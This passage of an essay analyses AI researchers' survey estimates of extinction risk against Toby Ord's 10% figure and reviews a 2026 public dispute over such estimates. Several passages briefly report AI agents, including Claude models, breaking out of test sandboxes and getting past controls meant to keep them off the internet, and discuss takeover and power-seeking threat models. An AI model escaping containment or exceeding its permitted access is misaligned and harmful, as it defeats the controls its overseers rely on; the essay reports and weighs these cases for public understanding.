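| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | at least half |
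| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |

In 2023, the shares for the three direct questions ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. The highest must be for the question about control, since only that question had a median of 10%.

None of these questions quite matches Ord's. The one with a 100-year limit uses his time period, and its outcome is close to his existential catastrophe, because a permanently disempowered humanity would have lost its potential. But it covers every way AI could bring this about, including deliberate misuse, which Ord may have left out. The survey's figure for this question is 5 percent, half of Ord's. The question about control is closer to what he meant by unaligned AI, but it has no time limit. The survey's figure for it is 10 percent, the same as Ord's.

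The question about control got the higher answer, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts offered two explanations in 2022. The difference could be chance, since different people had answered each question. Or people might find a specific story more believable than a vaguer one that includes it, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. Chance was a reasonable guess at the time, because the means were 4.8 points apart with a standard error (roughly, the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce) of about 2.7. In 2023, with far more answers, the gap was 3.2 points and the standard error only about 1.2. Chance now looks like a poor explanation, and mentioning loss of control probably raises people's estimates.

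The larger sample also addresses the complaint that few people answered the extinction questions. That was true in 2022, when each direct question had about 150 answers. But almost nine times as many people answered the general question in 2023, and the median stayed at 5% while the mean moved by half a percentage point. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, adds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the small groups were random subsets, and that nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered some version of the question.

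### Median or mean

On the question with the same time limit as Ord's estimate, his 10% lies between the median answer of 5% and the mean of 14.4%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If ten people in a hundred changed their answer from 10% to 70%, the mean would rise by six points and the median would stay the same.

The median better shows what a typical researcher believes. Someone with no opinion who trusts every respondent equally should adopt the mean, just as someone unsure which of several risk estimates is right should average them. That is a lot of trust to place in people who disagree this much. In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of exactly zero, which is hard to defend for any event that is logically possible.

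Between two-fifths and half of the researchers who answered the direct questions in 2023 gave a probability of ten percent or higher, so Ord's estimate isn't an outlier.

### How "half of researchers" spread

*2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) announced the first findings on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August 2022, the day after the survey closed. AI Impacts' summary, published the same day, reports that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which was the source of the later headlines. Immediately afterwards, it reports that a quarter gave a 0% chance.

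Hardly anyone outside the field noticed the survey until ChatGPT made AI a subject for newspaper columns. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of it, of which nine are from 2023 and five of those nine appeared in *The New York Times*. One was a column by Ezra Klein, who quoted the question about control in full and accurately reported its median answer of 10%, though he was citing a question that 162 people had answered.

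Another was an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two campaigners on the effects of technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. They wrote that the survey had asked over 700 researchers about AI risk, and that half had put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems at 10% or more. This combines figures from different groups of respondents. Roughly 700 people answered at least one question in the survey, but only 149 answered the one about future AI advances, and their median was 5%. The claim that half gave 10% or more fits either the 162 people who answered the question about control or the 559 who answered the one about extremely bad outcomes.

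The slogan was still true of the question about control a year later, when the survey received four times as many answers as the year before. But on the question that produced the original 48%, the share had fallen to 38%, so the 48% figure has been out of date since January 2024.

People distorted the survey result partly by shortening it. "Half of those who replied" became "half of AI researchers", and "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" became "extinction". Grace thinks the second change matters because some respondents commented that they were thinking of other disasters, and she suspects that the probability they assigned to literal extinction may be low. "At least 10%" is also easily misstated as "more than 10%", as it is once in the 2023 paper. The difference matters because people like round numbers, so many respondents probably answered exactly 10%.

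### The researchers who didn't reply

About five in six of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano tried to work out how much response bias could matter. He supposed that researchers concerned about risk were three times as likely to respond as the rest. If 180 of 1,000 researchers would give a 10% chance or more, and 30% of them reply but only 10% of the others do, AI Impacts receives 54 worried answers and 82 others. Worried researchers then make up 40% of the sample but only 18% of the field, which Christiano rounded to 20%. The overall response rate in this example is about 14%, which is consistent with the survey's actual rate.

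Grace thinks a bias that large is unlikely, for several reasons. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people quit when they saw the word "extinction". Response rates hardly changed when AI Impacts varied the logos and affiliations on its invitations, including those of groups known for worrying about AI. And people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply but gave higher risk estimates, so correcting for that would raise the survey's estimates.

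Her best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% called the subject a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" still gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, and they did not fill in a fifteen-minute questionnaire out of worry about AI risk.

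This is convincing evidence that AI safety researchers didn't respond in disproportionate numbers. It is weaker evidence that people who find the subject silly didn't stay away, since they may not have thought about it much. At least one prominent researcher did decline: Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, a former president of the main American AI society. He told *Scientific American*, in "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to say why they weren't taking part. Only twelve did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have. Grace acknowledges that AI Impacts could do more, for example by paying some people much more than the usual $50 and seeing whether the answers change.

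For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard an adapted version of the direct question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, and their mean was 50.5%. These answers are presumably higher mainly because people interested in AI risk go to events about it, though the wording also differed slightly and more than two years had passed. Any bias in the AI Impacts surveys is far smaller than that.

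### Whether the wording pushed people upwards

Dietterich objected more specifically that some questions tell people to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. The objection applies to the question behind the 48%, whose results people often quote without mentioning the assumption. It doesn't apply to the three direct questions, which don't include the assumption and got answers at least as high.

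The evidence is stronger that asking directly about extinction makes people give it a higher probability. In 2023 the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes was 9% when respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, but the mean was 16.2% when the question mentioned only the disaster. Between the two surveys, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean on the general extinction question rose slightly. Both should have fallen if researchers had become less worried in 2023.

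Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. That criticism seems fair, and it also applies to Ord's term "unaligned AI". Two people can both answer 10% while one is thinking of a machine that seizes power and the other of an engineered virus.

Respondents might also write "5%" when they mean something much smaller, as the American graduates seemed to do when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format of its question. Grace doubts it. Someone whose real guess is one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. People who had thought a lot about the subject also gave slightly higher numbers than the rest, and they would probably have noticed by now if they had been wrong by a factor of thousands. But nobody has tested AI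 researchers with the other format, so this remains a guess.

### What changed after 2016

Ord partly justified his 20% chance of losing control by saying that alignment researchers find their problem very hard. In 2016 the wider field didn't share that view, but it has since moved towards it. (For the 2016 answer on safety research, AI Impacts now gives 49%, a point more than the original paper.)

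| Researchers' views of the alignment problem | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Less valuable to work on now than other problems | 63% | 40% | – |
| More valuable to work on now | 8% | 27% | – |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. Many more researchers came to think that the problem was hard and worth working on, but the typical researcher didn't become more pessimistic about the outcome. Perhaps researchers expect the extra work to succeed, or perhaps people write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

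The 2023 survey also gives sceptics some support. Respondents estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median answer was at least "even chance" for ten of the traits, but lower for taking actions to attain power, on which Ord's main scenario depends. When AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about AI come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

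### Other surveys, other questions

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, had a median of 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor used the tournament as evidence that no such estimate is reliable.

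Those experts may be closer to Ord than their estimates suggest, because they were asked only about extinction, and over a period that ends about twenty years before his. His number is much harder to reconcile with the superforecasters' 0.38%, unless he thinks nearly all of the danger lies in catastrophes that leave survivors.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find the reasons for such differences, and published the results in 2025. Field found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Over three-quarters of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Ord's argument about why an AI would seek power. The least worried were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Field took that as a reason to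 explain the basics better, which may be right, but it's equally possible that people who aren't worried don't read about these ideas.

Some other surveys sound relevant but asked about something else:

- In 2022, 36% of 327 members of the Association for Computational Linguistics agreed that a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war was a plausible result of AI, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports. "Plausible" could mean 1% or 40%.
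- UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of over 4,000 researchers, which asked "What worries you most about AI?" The team's answer to its own title was that the survey suggests not. But a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which 86% of the AI Impacts respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace also notes that this survey had a response rate of only 4%.
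- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic, so this 10% has almost nothing to do with Ord's.

Attitudes to the speed of AI development seem to have shifted. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. The questions are too different for an exact comparison. We also can't infer people's estimates of the risk from their support for a slowdown, because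 some would support one over a 2% chance of extinction and others are thinking of jobs.

Papers that cite these surveys don't always use their numbers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models a race between AI developers, cites the researchers' medians as 5 to 10%. Its main calculation uses 75%, the AI Futures Project's estimate for development at full speed, and its cautious alternative uses 25%, the Samotsvety forecasting group's estimate for an AI takeover by 2100. In the model, lowering the risk from 75% to 25% cuts the benefit of coordination from 69 percentage points to 21. One reason to start with a high figure is that the model assumes a full-speed race is already happening, which the survey questions don't.

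### Do AI researchers know anything special about AI's future?

In his review of *The Precipice*, Fodor argued that AI researchers lack expertise in forecasting, because they learn statistical and computational techniques for particular problems and nothing in their training covers extrapolating trends or studying how earlier technologies developed. Shah replied that he didn't see why people kept saying this. He agreed that researchers probably weren't great at such forecasts, given how inconsistent their survey answers were. But if he knew nothing himself and wanted to guess when AGI would arrive, he would still ask them, because he doubted that experts in extrapolation would know which trends to extrapolate without talking to AI researchers first.

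The later surveys support Shah's concession. In 2023, researchers' estimates put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when they were given a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when they were given a year and asked for a probability. The combined estimate moved from 2060 to 2047 in a little over a year, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The estimated date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier but was still 2116. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the 2024 survey, includes the phrase "sooner than we thought".

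Fodor would need to show that someone else forecasts better than researchers do. The tournament allows a rough test. Experts gave AI about a 9% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it about 2%. It happened in July 2025, so both groups were much too sceptical, but the experts were less wrong. This is slim evidence, but it favours Shah, because it suggests that researchers forecast the speed of AI progress poorly but still better than superforecasters do.

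None of this applies to Ord's second factor, which depends partly on how companies and governments behave under pressure, a subject on which AI researchers have no advantage. But Fodor can't infer a low risk from their ignorance. Shah allowed that someone could defend the view that nobody can know when AGI will arrive, but he thought it "ridiculous" to conclude from this that the risk is low. When the experts misjudged the Olympiad, they expected AI to take longer than it did.

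Grace claims less for her surveys than many of the people who quote them. She considers the results rough guesses, useful mainly because they show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. The surveys can show this even if the forecasts in them are inaccurate.

### Whether agreement with Ord confirms his number

Ord's first factor, a 50% chance of AGI this century, came largely from AI experts, so it is not independent of what researchers say in surveys. In 2022 AI Impacts surveyed researchers from the same two conferences as the survey he cites, asked almost the same questions, and even contacted some of the same people. If the new answers make AGI this century look likely, the same community is repeating its opinion, and averaging Ord's 50% with a later survey counts that community twice.

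The 2016 and 2023 samples don't fully overlap. Half of the 2023 respondents had spent no more than five years in their area of AI, so most of that half won't have been in the 2016 sample. The 2023 respondents had also seen ChatGPT, which is new evidence. Their later forecasts are a reason to raise Ord's 50%, but they don't show that he was right to choose it.

Ord didn't take the second factor, his 20%, from the survey. Someone who gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance once AGI exists can't consistently put the overall risk from AGI above 5%, even if AGI is certain to arrive. Using the 2023 mean, the limit is 9%. So on the question most like Ord's calculation, researchers expect AGI sooner than he did in 2020 but think it less dangerous, and the two differences partly cancel out.

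The median answer to the question about control was 10%, which matches Ord's total and didn't come from his inputs. But it is weaker support than an independent measurement would be, because Ord and many of the researchers learned the argument from the same few writers, above all Stuart Russell, and AI Impacts printed Russell's version in the survey. The best evidence of independent opinion comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, since they were the least likely to have picked up a number from anyone, and their median was 5%.

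## How "one in ten" returned in public statements

On 9 September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The post had 37 million views by the next day. The researcher was giving his own estimate, which was numerically similar to Ord's but covered only human extinction, and over a decade rather than a century. The dispute that followed was about this and similar estimates, and only indirectly about *The Precipice*.

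### Journalists who quoted Ord

When the book came out, a journalist could ask Ord what he meant. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, from April 2020, draws on an interview with him and is carefully reported. The writer attributes the one in ten to Ord, calls his total of one in six very rough, gives the period as the next hundred years, and explains that the disaster could be a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The article also reports that Ord thinks of unaligned AI as something like an extremely powerful totalitarian, and that researchers are dismayed when people picture a robot takeover. It leaves out his factor of 3 and the multiplication behind the 10%, but gives readers roughly the right idea.

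By 2026 journalists could quote people more famous than Ord. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed influential figures who had given similar odds for years. It named Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but did not name Ord.

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio for work on neural networks, later won a Nobel Prize, and left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he first put the chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity at 10% that year and raised it a year later. In October 2026 he told *The Guardian* that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction in the next few decades. The low end of his range matches Ord's number, but that doesn't show that he got it from Ord, because people who are guessing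 tend to pick round numbers and extinction is only part of what Ord's 10% covers.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that he had spent about three years in AI research, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic, and that he left two months before his shares would have vested. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon thought Anthropic believed itself to be the only responsible laboratory and was therefore racing to reach superintelligence first. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

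The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces his post in full. Hubinger confirmed that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and said he personally put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His "next decade" runs to 2036, whereas Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030.

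Other researchers soon supported them. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that the more senior ones were generally more concerned. As an employee, he was well placed to report what people inside the companies believed, though this doesn't establish that they were right. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher who works at neither company, wrote in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) that he thought many of their employees held such views but wasn't sure that most did.

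Paul Christiano, who had once estimated that AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, joined OpenAI's board on the Wednesday. The widely quoted parts of his statement gave no percentage this time. He saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He also wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. His main worry is therefore closer to existential catastrophe in Ord's sense than to the extinction Hubinger warned of.

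The same evening, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the figure. He called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

These remarks are consistent, because someone who can't settle on an estimate can still rule some out, such as 1%. Ord did this in 2020 when he suggested starting between 5% and 95%. The position still needs an argument for excluding low estimates. Hinton argued that humanity has never dealt with a technology that may soon be more intelligent than people. That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but LeCun and other sceptics would say that it doesn't exclude 1%.

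Hinton used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away. He later said 10 to 20 years, and now says perhaps ten or less. Yet the probability he gives has changed little since 2024. If 10% once covered forty years and now covers ten, the implied risk per year is about four times as high. Either he has become much more worried than his percentage indicates, or he never meant it to be precise enough for this calculation.

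At the end of the month the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonies from current and former laboratory staff. In one, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". Reuters reported this in a story that The Jerusalem Post also ran, as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, gave no number and said it was anybody's guess whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job or dying.

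### Ten per cent of what, and by when

Hubinger, Hinton and Nanda are machine learning researchers and Ord is a philosopher. Their estimates differ in more than authorship.

| Who | Figure | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | about 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, including some that leave survivors | 100 years |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
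| Nanda, September 2026 | at least 10% | AI leads to human extinction | Not stated in the Reuters report |
| Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | The next few decades |

A simple way to compare different periods is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If *r* is the yearly risk, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

- For 10% in a century, *r* is about 0.1% a year.
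- For 10% in a decade, *r* is about 1% a year.
- Ten decades at 10% each give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

On this reading Hubinger's danger is ten times as intense as Ord's, and humanity would probably not survive the century.

But neither man assumes a constant rate. Ord's risk depends on when AGI arrives, and he describes the present as a temporary period of danger. Hubinger worries that people will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. If they got through that stage safely, the yearly risk could fall sharply, and his figure for the century might be only slightly higher than his figure for the decade. The 65% figure shows how much the length of the period matters, but Hubinger hasn't forecast it.

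Much of the apparent gap between Ord and Hubinger comes from comparing a forecast made in 2020 with one made in 2026. In July 2026, Ord put the chance of transformative AI by 2038 at 50%. If he still put the chance of people losing control of it at 20%, the combined chance would be 10%, the same as in 2020, but for systems arriving within twelve years instead of a hundred. Ord has not published this calculation, and the catastrophe could come some time after the AI.

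The difference between the events is harder to adjust for. If half the catastrophes Ord had in mind killed everyone (a share invented for illustration), his figure for extinction would be 5%. Hubinger's would be at least twice that and could be much higher, because "more than 10%" sets only a minimum, whereas Ord was giving the middle of a range.

It is also unclear whether Hubinger's estimate allows for attempts to prevent the disaster, as Ord's does. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports him as saying that current risks are low and that the 10% applies to a future without proper safeguards. The post contains no such condition. If Maxwell is right, Hubinger's overall estimate could be lower than 10%, since people might put proper safeguards in place.

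### Researchers who rejected the estimates

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who helped start Google Brain, told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". In December 2023, he had told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. That is a million times smaller than Ord's figure for the same period. His estimate needs evidence at least as much as Hubinger's does.

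Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed LeCun after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. LeCun, who had left Meta and started AMI Labs, was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the title, however, referred to incidents like the hack rather than to extinction. LeCun said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, in leaky, badly designed sandboxes.

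Some security specialists partly agree. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, though he wouldn't predict the future. But Anthropic's account of its own cases has moved away from LeCun's. In July it described three break-ins by its Claude models as operational failures more than alignment failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it said that faulty test setups had made the break-ins possible and that the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness had led them to go ahead. Better sandboxes would have stopped these systems, but there would still be reason to contain them.

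Ng and LeCun disagree about who benefits from the warnings. Ng thinks the industry stokes fear to win publicity and shape regulation, while LeCun calls the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. There is little evidence of a campaign. Constantin's outlet looked into the many posts that followed Coxon's and found that people were imitating him rather than coordinating. Lambert pointed out that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* beforehand, but thought nobody involved had expected the result. Coxon had also given up shares by leaving early, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote the company.

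Lambert's own objection is more technical. Hubinger's short deadline makes most sense if AI soon takes over the work of improving AI and progress speeds up sharply. Lambert instead expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models become superhuman in some areas, such as mathematics and software, but keep serious weaknesses in intuition and creativity, and people and organisations remain bottlenecks. He admits that the researchers he disagrees with have repeatedly been right about AI's capabilities. He considers it useless to estimate the chance of annihilation, but then gives a vague estimate himself, saying he thinks the chance is too low to be worth discussing, which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

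Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, accepted that superintelligence would presumably come one day, but he had never seen anyone explain convincingly how a superintelligent system with a motive to take over would go on to kill everyone. This is a stronger objection to Hubinger's estimate than to Ord's. Survivors on remote islands would prove Hubinger wrong, but Ord would still count the outcome as an existential catastrophe if they had no prospect of rebuilding civilisation.

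### How people outside the laboratories hear 10%

According to Axios, people inside an AI laboratory may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but people outside compare it with risks they know, and almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Axios gave the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

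This is a journalist's interpretation, but the reaction on *Newsnight* fits it. Ball recounts in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that when Hinton called Hubinger's figure not unreasonable, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, said "Wow. Oh my god." An AI researcher would probably have been less surprised, since many of those AI Impacts surveyed had given 10% or more themselves.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia and is not a machine learning researcher, complained that Hinton's number wasn't based on science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said you wouldn't get in a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of overturning.

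Hinton's car comparison is inconsistent with treating the number as a mere signal of seriousness. People knowingly accept the risk of a crash every day because it is tiny, so the comparison persuades only if 10% is at least roughly right. Ord is more consistent here, since he offers his figure as a real credence.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published in late November, the psychologist Steven Pinker replied to the blogger Scott Alexander, whose estimates of extinction from AI range from one in five to one in three. Neither is a machine learning researcher. Pinker remarked that Alexander's estimates made extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. An election is a fairer comparison than a plane or a car, although Pinker meant to make the estimate look absurd. It will happen only once, so its odds come from people's judgement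 rather than a known frequency, though everyone will know in 2028 whether the odds on Rubio were sensible.

Some accounts distorted the estimate within days. Maxwell's headline dropped the "more than", which CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept. 凤凰网 credited the estimate to Coxon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts his period by more than half. Her table of famous people's p(doom) also changes what was estimated. She defines the term as the probability of extinction and lists Amodei at 10% to 25%, but he told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

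It is unclear whether the number caused the panic. Coxon's post didn't give a probability, and it had over 110 million views that week, around three times as many as Hubinger's. Axios thought Hubinger's support had made the warning far more explosive. That may have been right, but he contributed his seniority and his employer's name as well as his 10% estimate. Tim Harford, an economics writer, suggested two other causes: the timing, soon after the Hugging Face hack, and Hubinger's strangely cheerful exclamation mark.

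To measure how the percentage affected readers, researchers would have to show some people Hubinger's post as he wrote it and others a version that says "a real possibility" instead. The studies of American graduates and NATO officers give each side some support, since the graduates' estimates depended heavily on the format of the question and the officers disagreed about what words like "unlikely" meant.

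### Whether researchers should give a number

Bryan Cantrill, a computer engineer, made the moral case against Hubinger and Coxon. As a first-year student, he and some friends played a prank by running into a room full of people writing term papers and announcing that a computer virus was spreading. People tore out cables and lost their work, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they confessed. In *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026), he argued that experts hold the public's trust, that fear spreads faster than any evidence that follows it, and that a large number of frightened experts then starts to look like evidence. He pointed out that a risk of more than 10% in a decade means a newborn has more than one chance in ten of being killed by AI before middle school. He wrote that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he found only vague claims about bioweapons and hacked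 infrastructure.

The most important difference between the prank and Hubinger's statement is that Hubinger believes what he wrote, while Cantrill and his friends knew there was no virus. An expert who privately thinks the risk is above 10% and says nothing publicly would also be abusing the public's trust. Geoffrey Irving, a machine learning researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, took this view when he joined the Palisade project. "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct," he told Reuters. Coxon had complained that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press while expressing fear in private.

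Cantrill's argument about the physical world deserves more attention than his argument about fear. He builds computers, and he wrote that engineering takes more than intelligence because someone has to act on physical things, and robots can't yet do most of this. He also wrote that machines have only as much power in the world as people allow them. The Hugging Face agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, which weakens his claim about power but not his claim about physical work. An AI might pay or deceive people into doing that work, as Ord suggested, but this takes time and leaves traces. That is a reason to think Hubinger's ten years is too short, but it is a weaker objection to a period of a hundred years.

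Jake Gold, an infrastructure engineer who liked Cantrill's essay, objected specifically to the percentage. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026), he argued that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, so journalists who hear 10% from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, like an epidemiologist's forecast, which can draw on earlier outbreaks. Gold noted that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that neither he nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. He accepted that credences can help people compare and update their beliefs, but he wanted researchers to warn the public without numbers.

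Hubinger's age does little to settle this. Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, found the figure reasonable, while Ng and LeCun, who are also very experienced, think it is nonsense. Gold has a stronger point about what listeners assume, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that no special evidence supports such numbers. But Gold's own warning, that AI "poses serious risks", is vague in the way Ord wanted to avoid by giving numbers.

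A researcher could meet most of Gold's objection by keeping the number and explaining where it came from. Hubinger's post names the event, sets a deadline, uses the word "personally" and mentions the missing alignment plan. It doesn't explain why he says 10% and not 1%, or how far off he thinks he could be. If he had added that the 10% was a judgement nobody can check against past cases, readers would have been less likely to mistake it for a measurement. Lambert, who thinks the estimate is useless, gave Hubinger credit for writing "kill all humans", because people who talk about existential risk often mean very different things.

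Amanda Shendruk, who writes a newsletter of charts, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argued that only the speaker's reputation supports the number, and that averaging many baseless numbers produces another baseless number. She is right that p(doom) isn't a statistic, and Ord would agree. But "baseless" goes too far, because a hunch can rest on reasons others can examine, as Shah showed when he gave his probability for each step. The public rarely hears those reasons along with the percentage, though, and the posts of September 2026 gave them only a sentence or two.

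The science writer Philip Ball thought it was a mistake to argue about the percentages at all. In his view, the industry has set the terms of the debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and the public wrongly assumes that the people who build a technology know best how it will affect the world. This is a fair criticism of much of the coverage, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and several of the most outspoken critics of the warnings, including LeCun and Ng, also build AI.

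Harford asked what the numbers are for, since people make predictions to pass the time, get attention or build a reputation, and only sometimes to help anyone make a decision. He preferred forecasts that can be checked, and mentioned a new project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of smaller disasters as well as enormous ones. He also retold a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they couldn't have learned from it that the demand would be for laptops and games consoles.

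A correct p(doom) would have the same limitation. A government could use it to decide how much effort the problem deserves, which is roughly what Ord wanted from his table, but not which laboratory to inspect or which system to delay. Christiano's warning is more useful for those decisions, although it contains no percentage. He warned against building superintelligence before alignment is more robust, and said what he expected to happen if people did. The warning doesn't include how likely he thinks people are to build it anyway.
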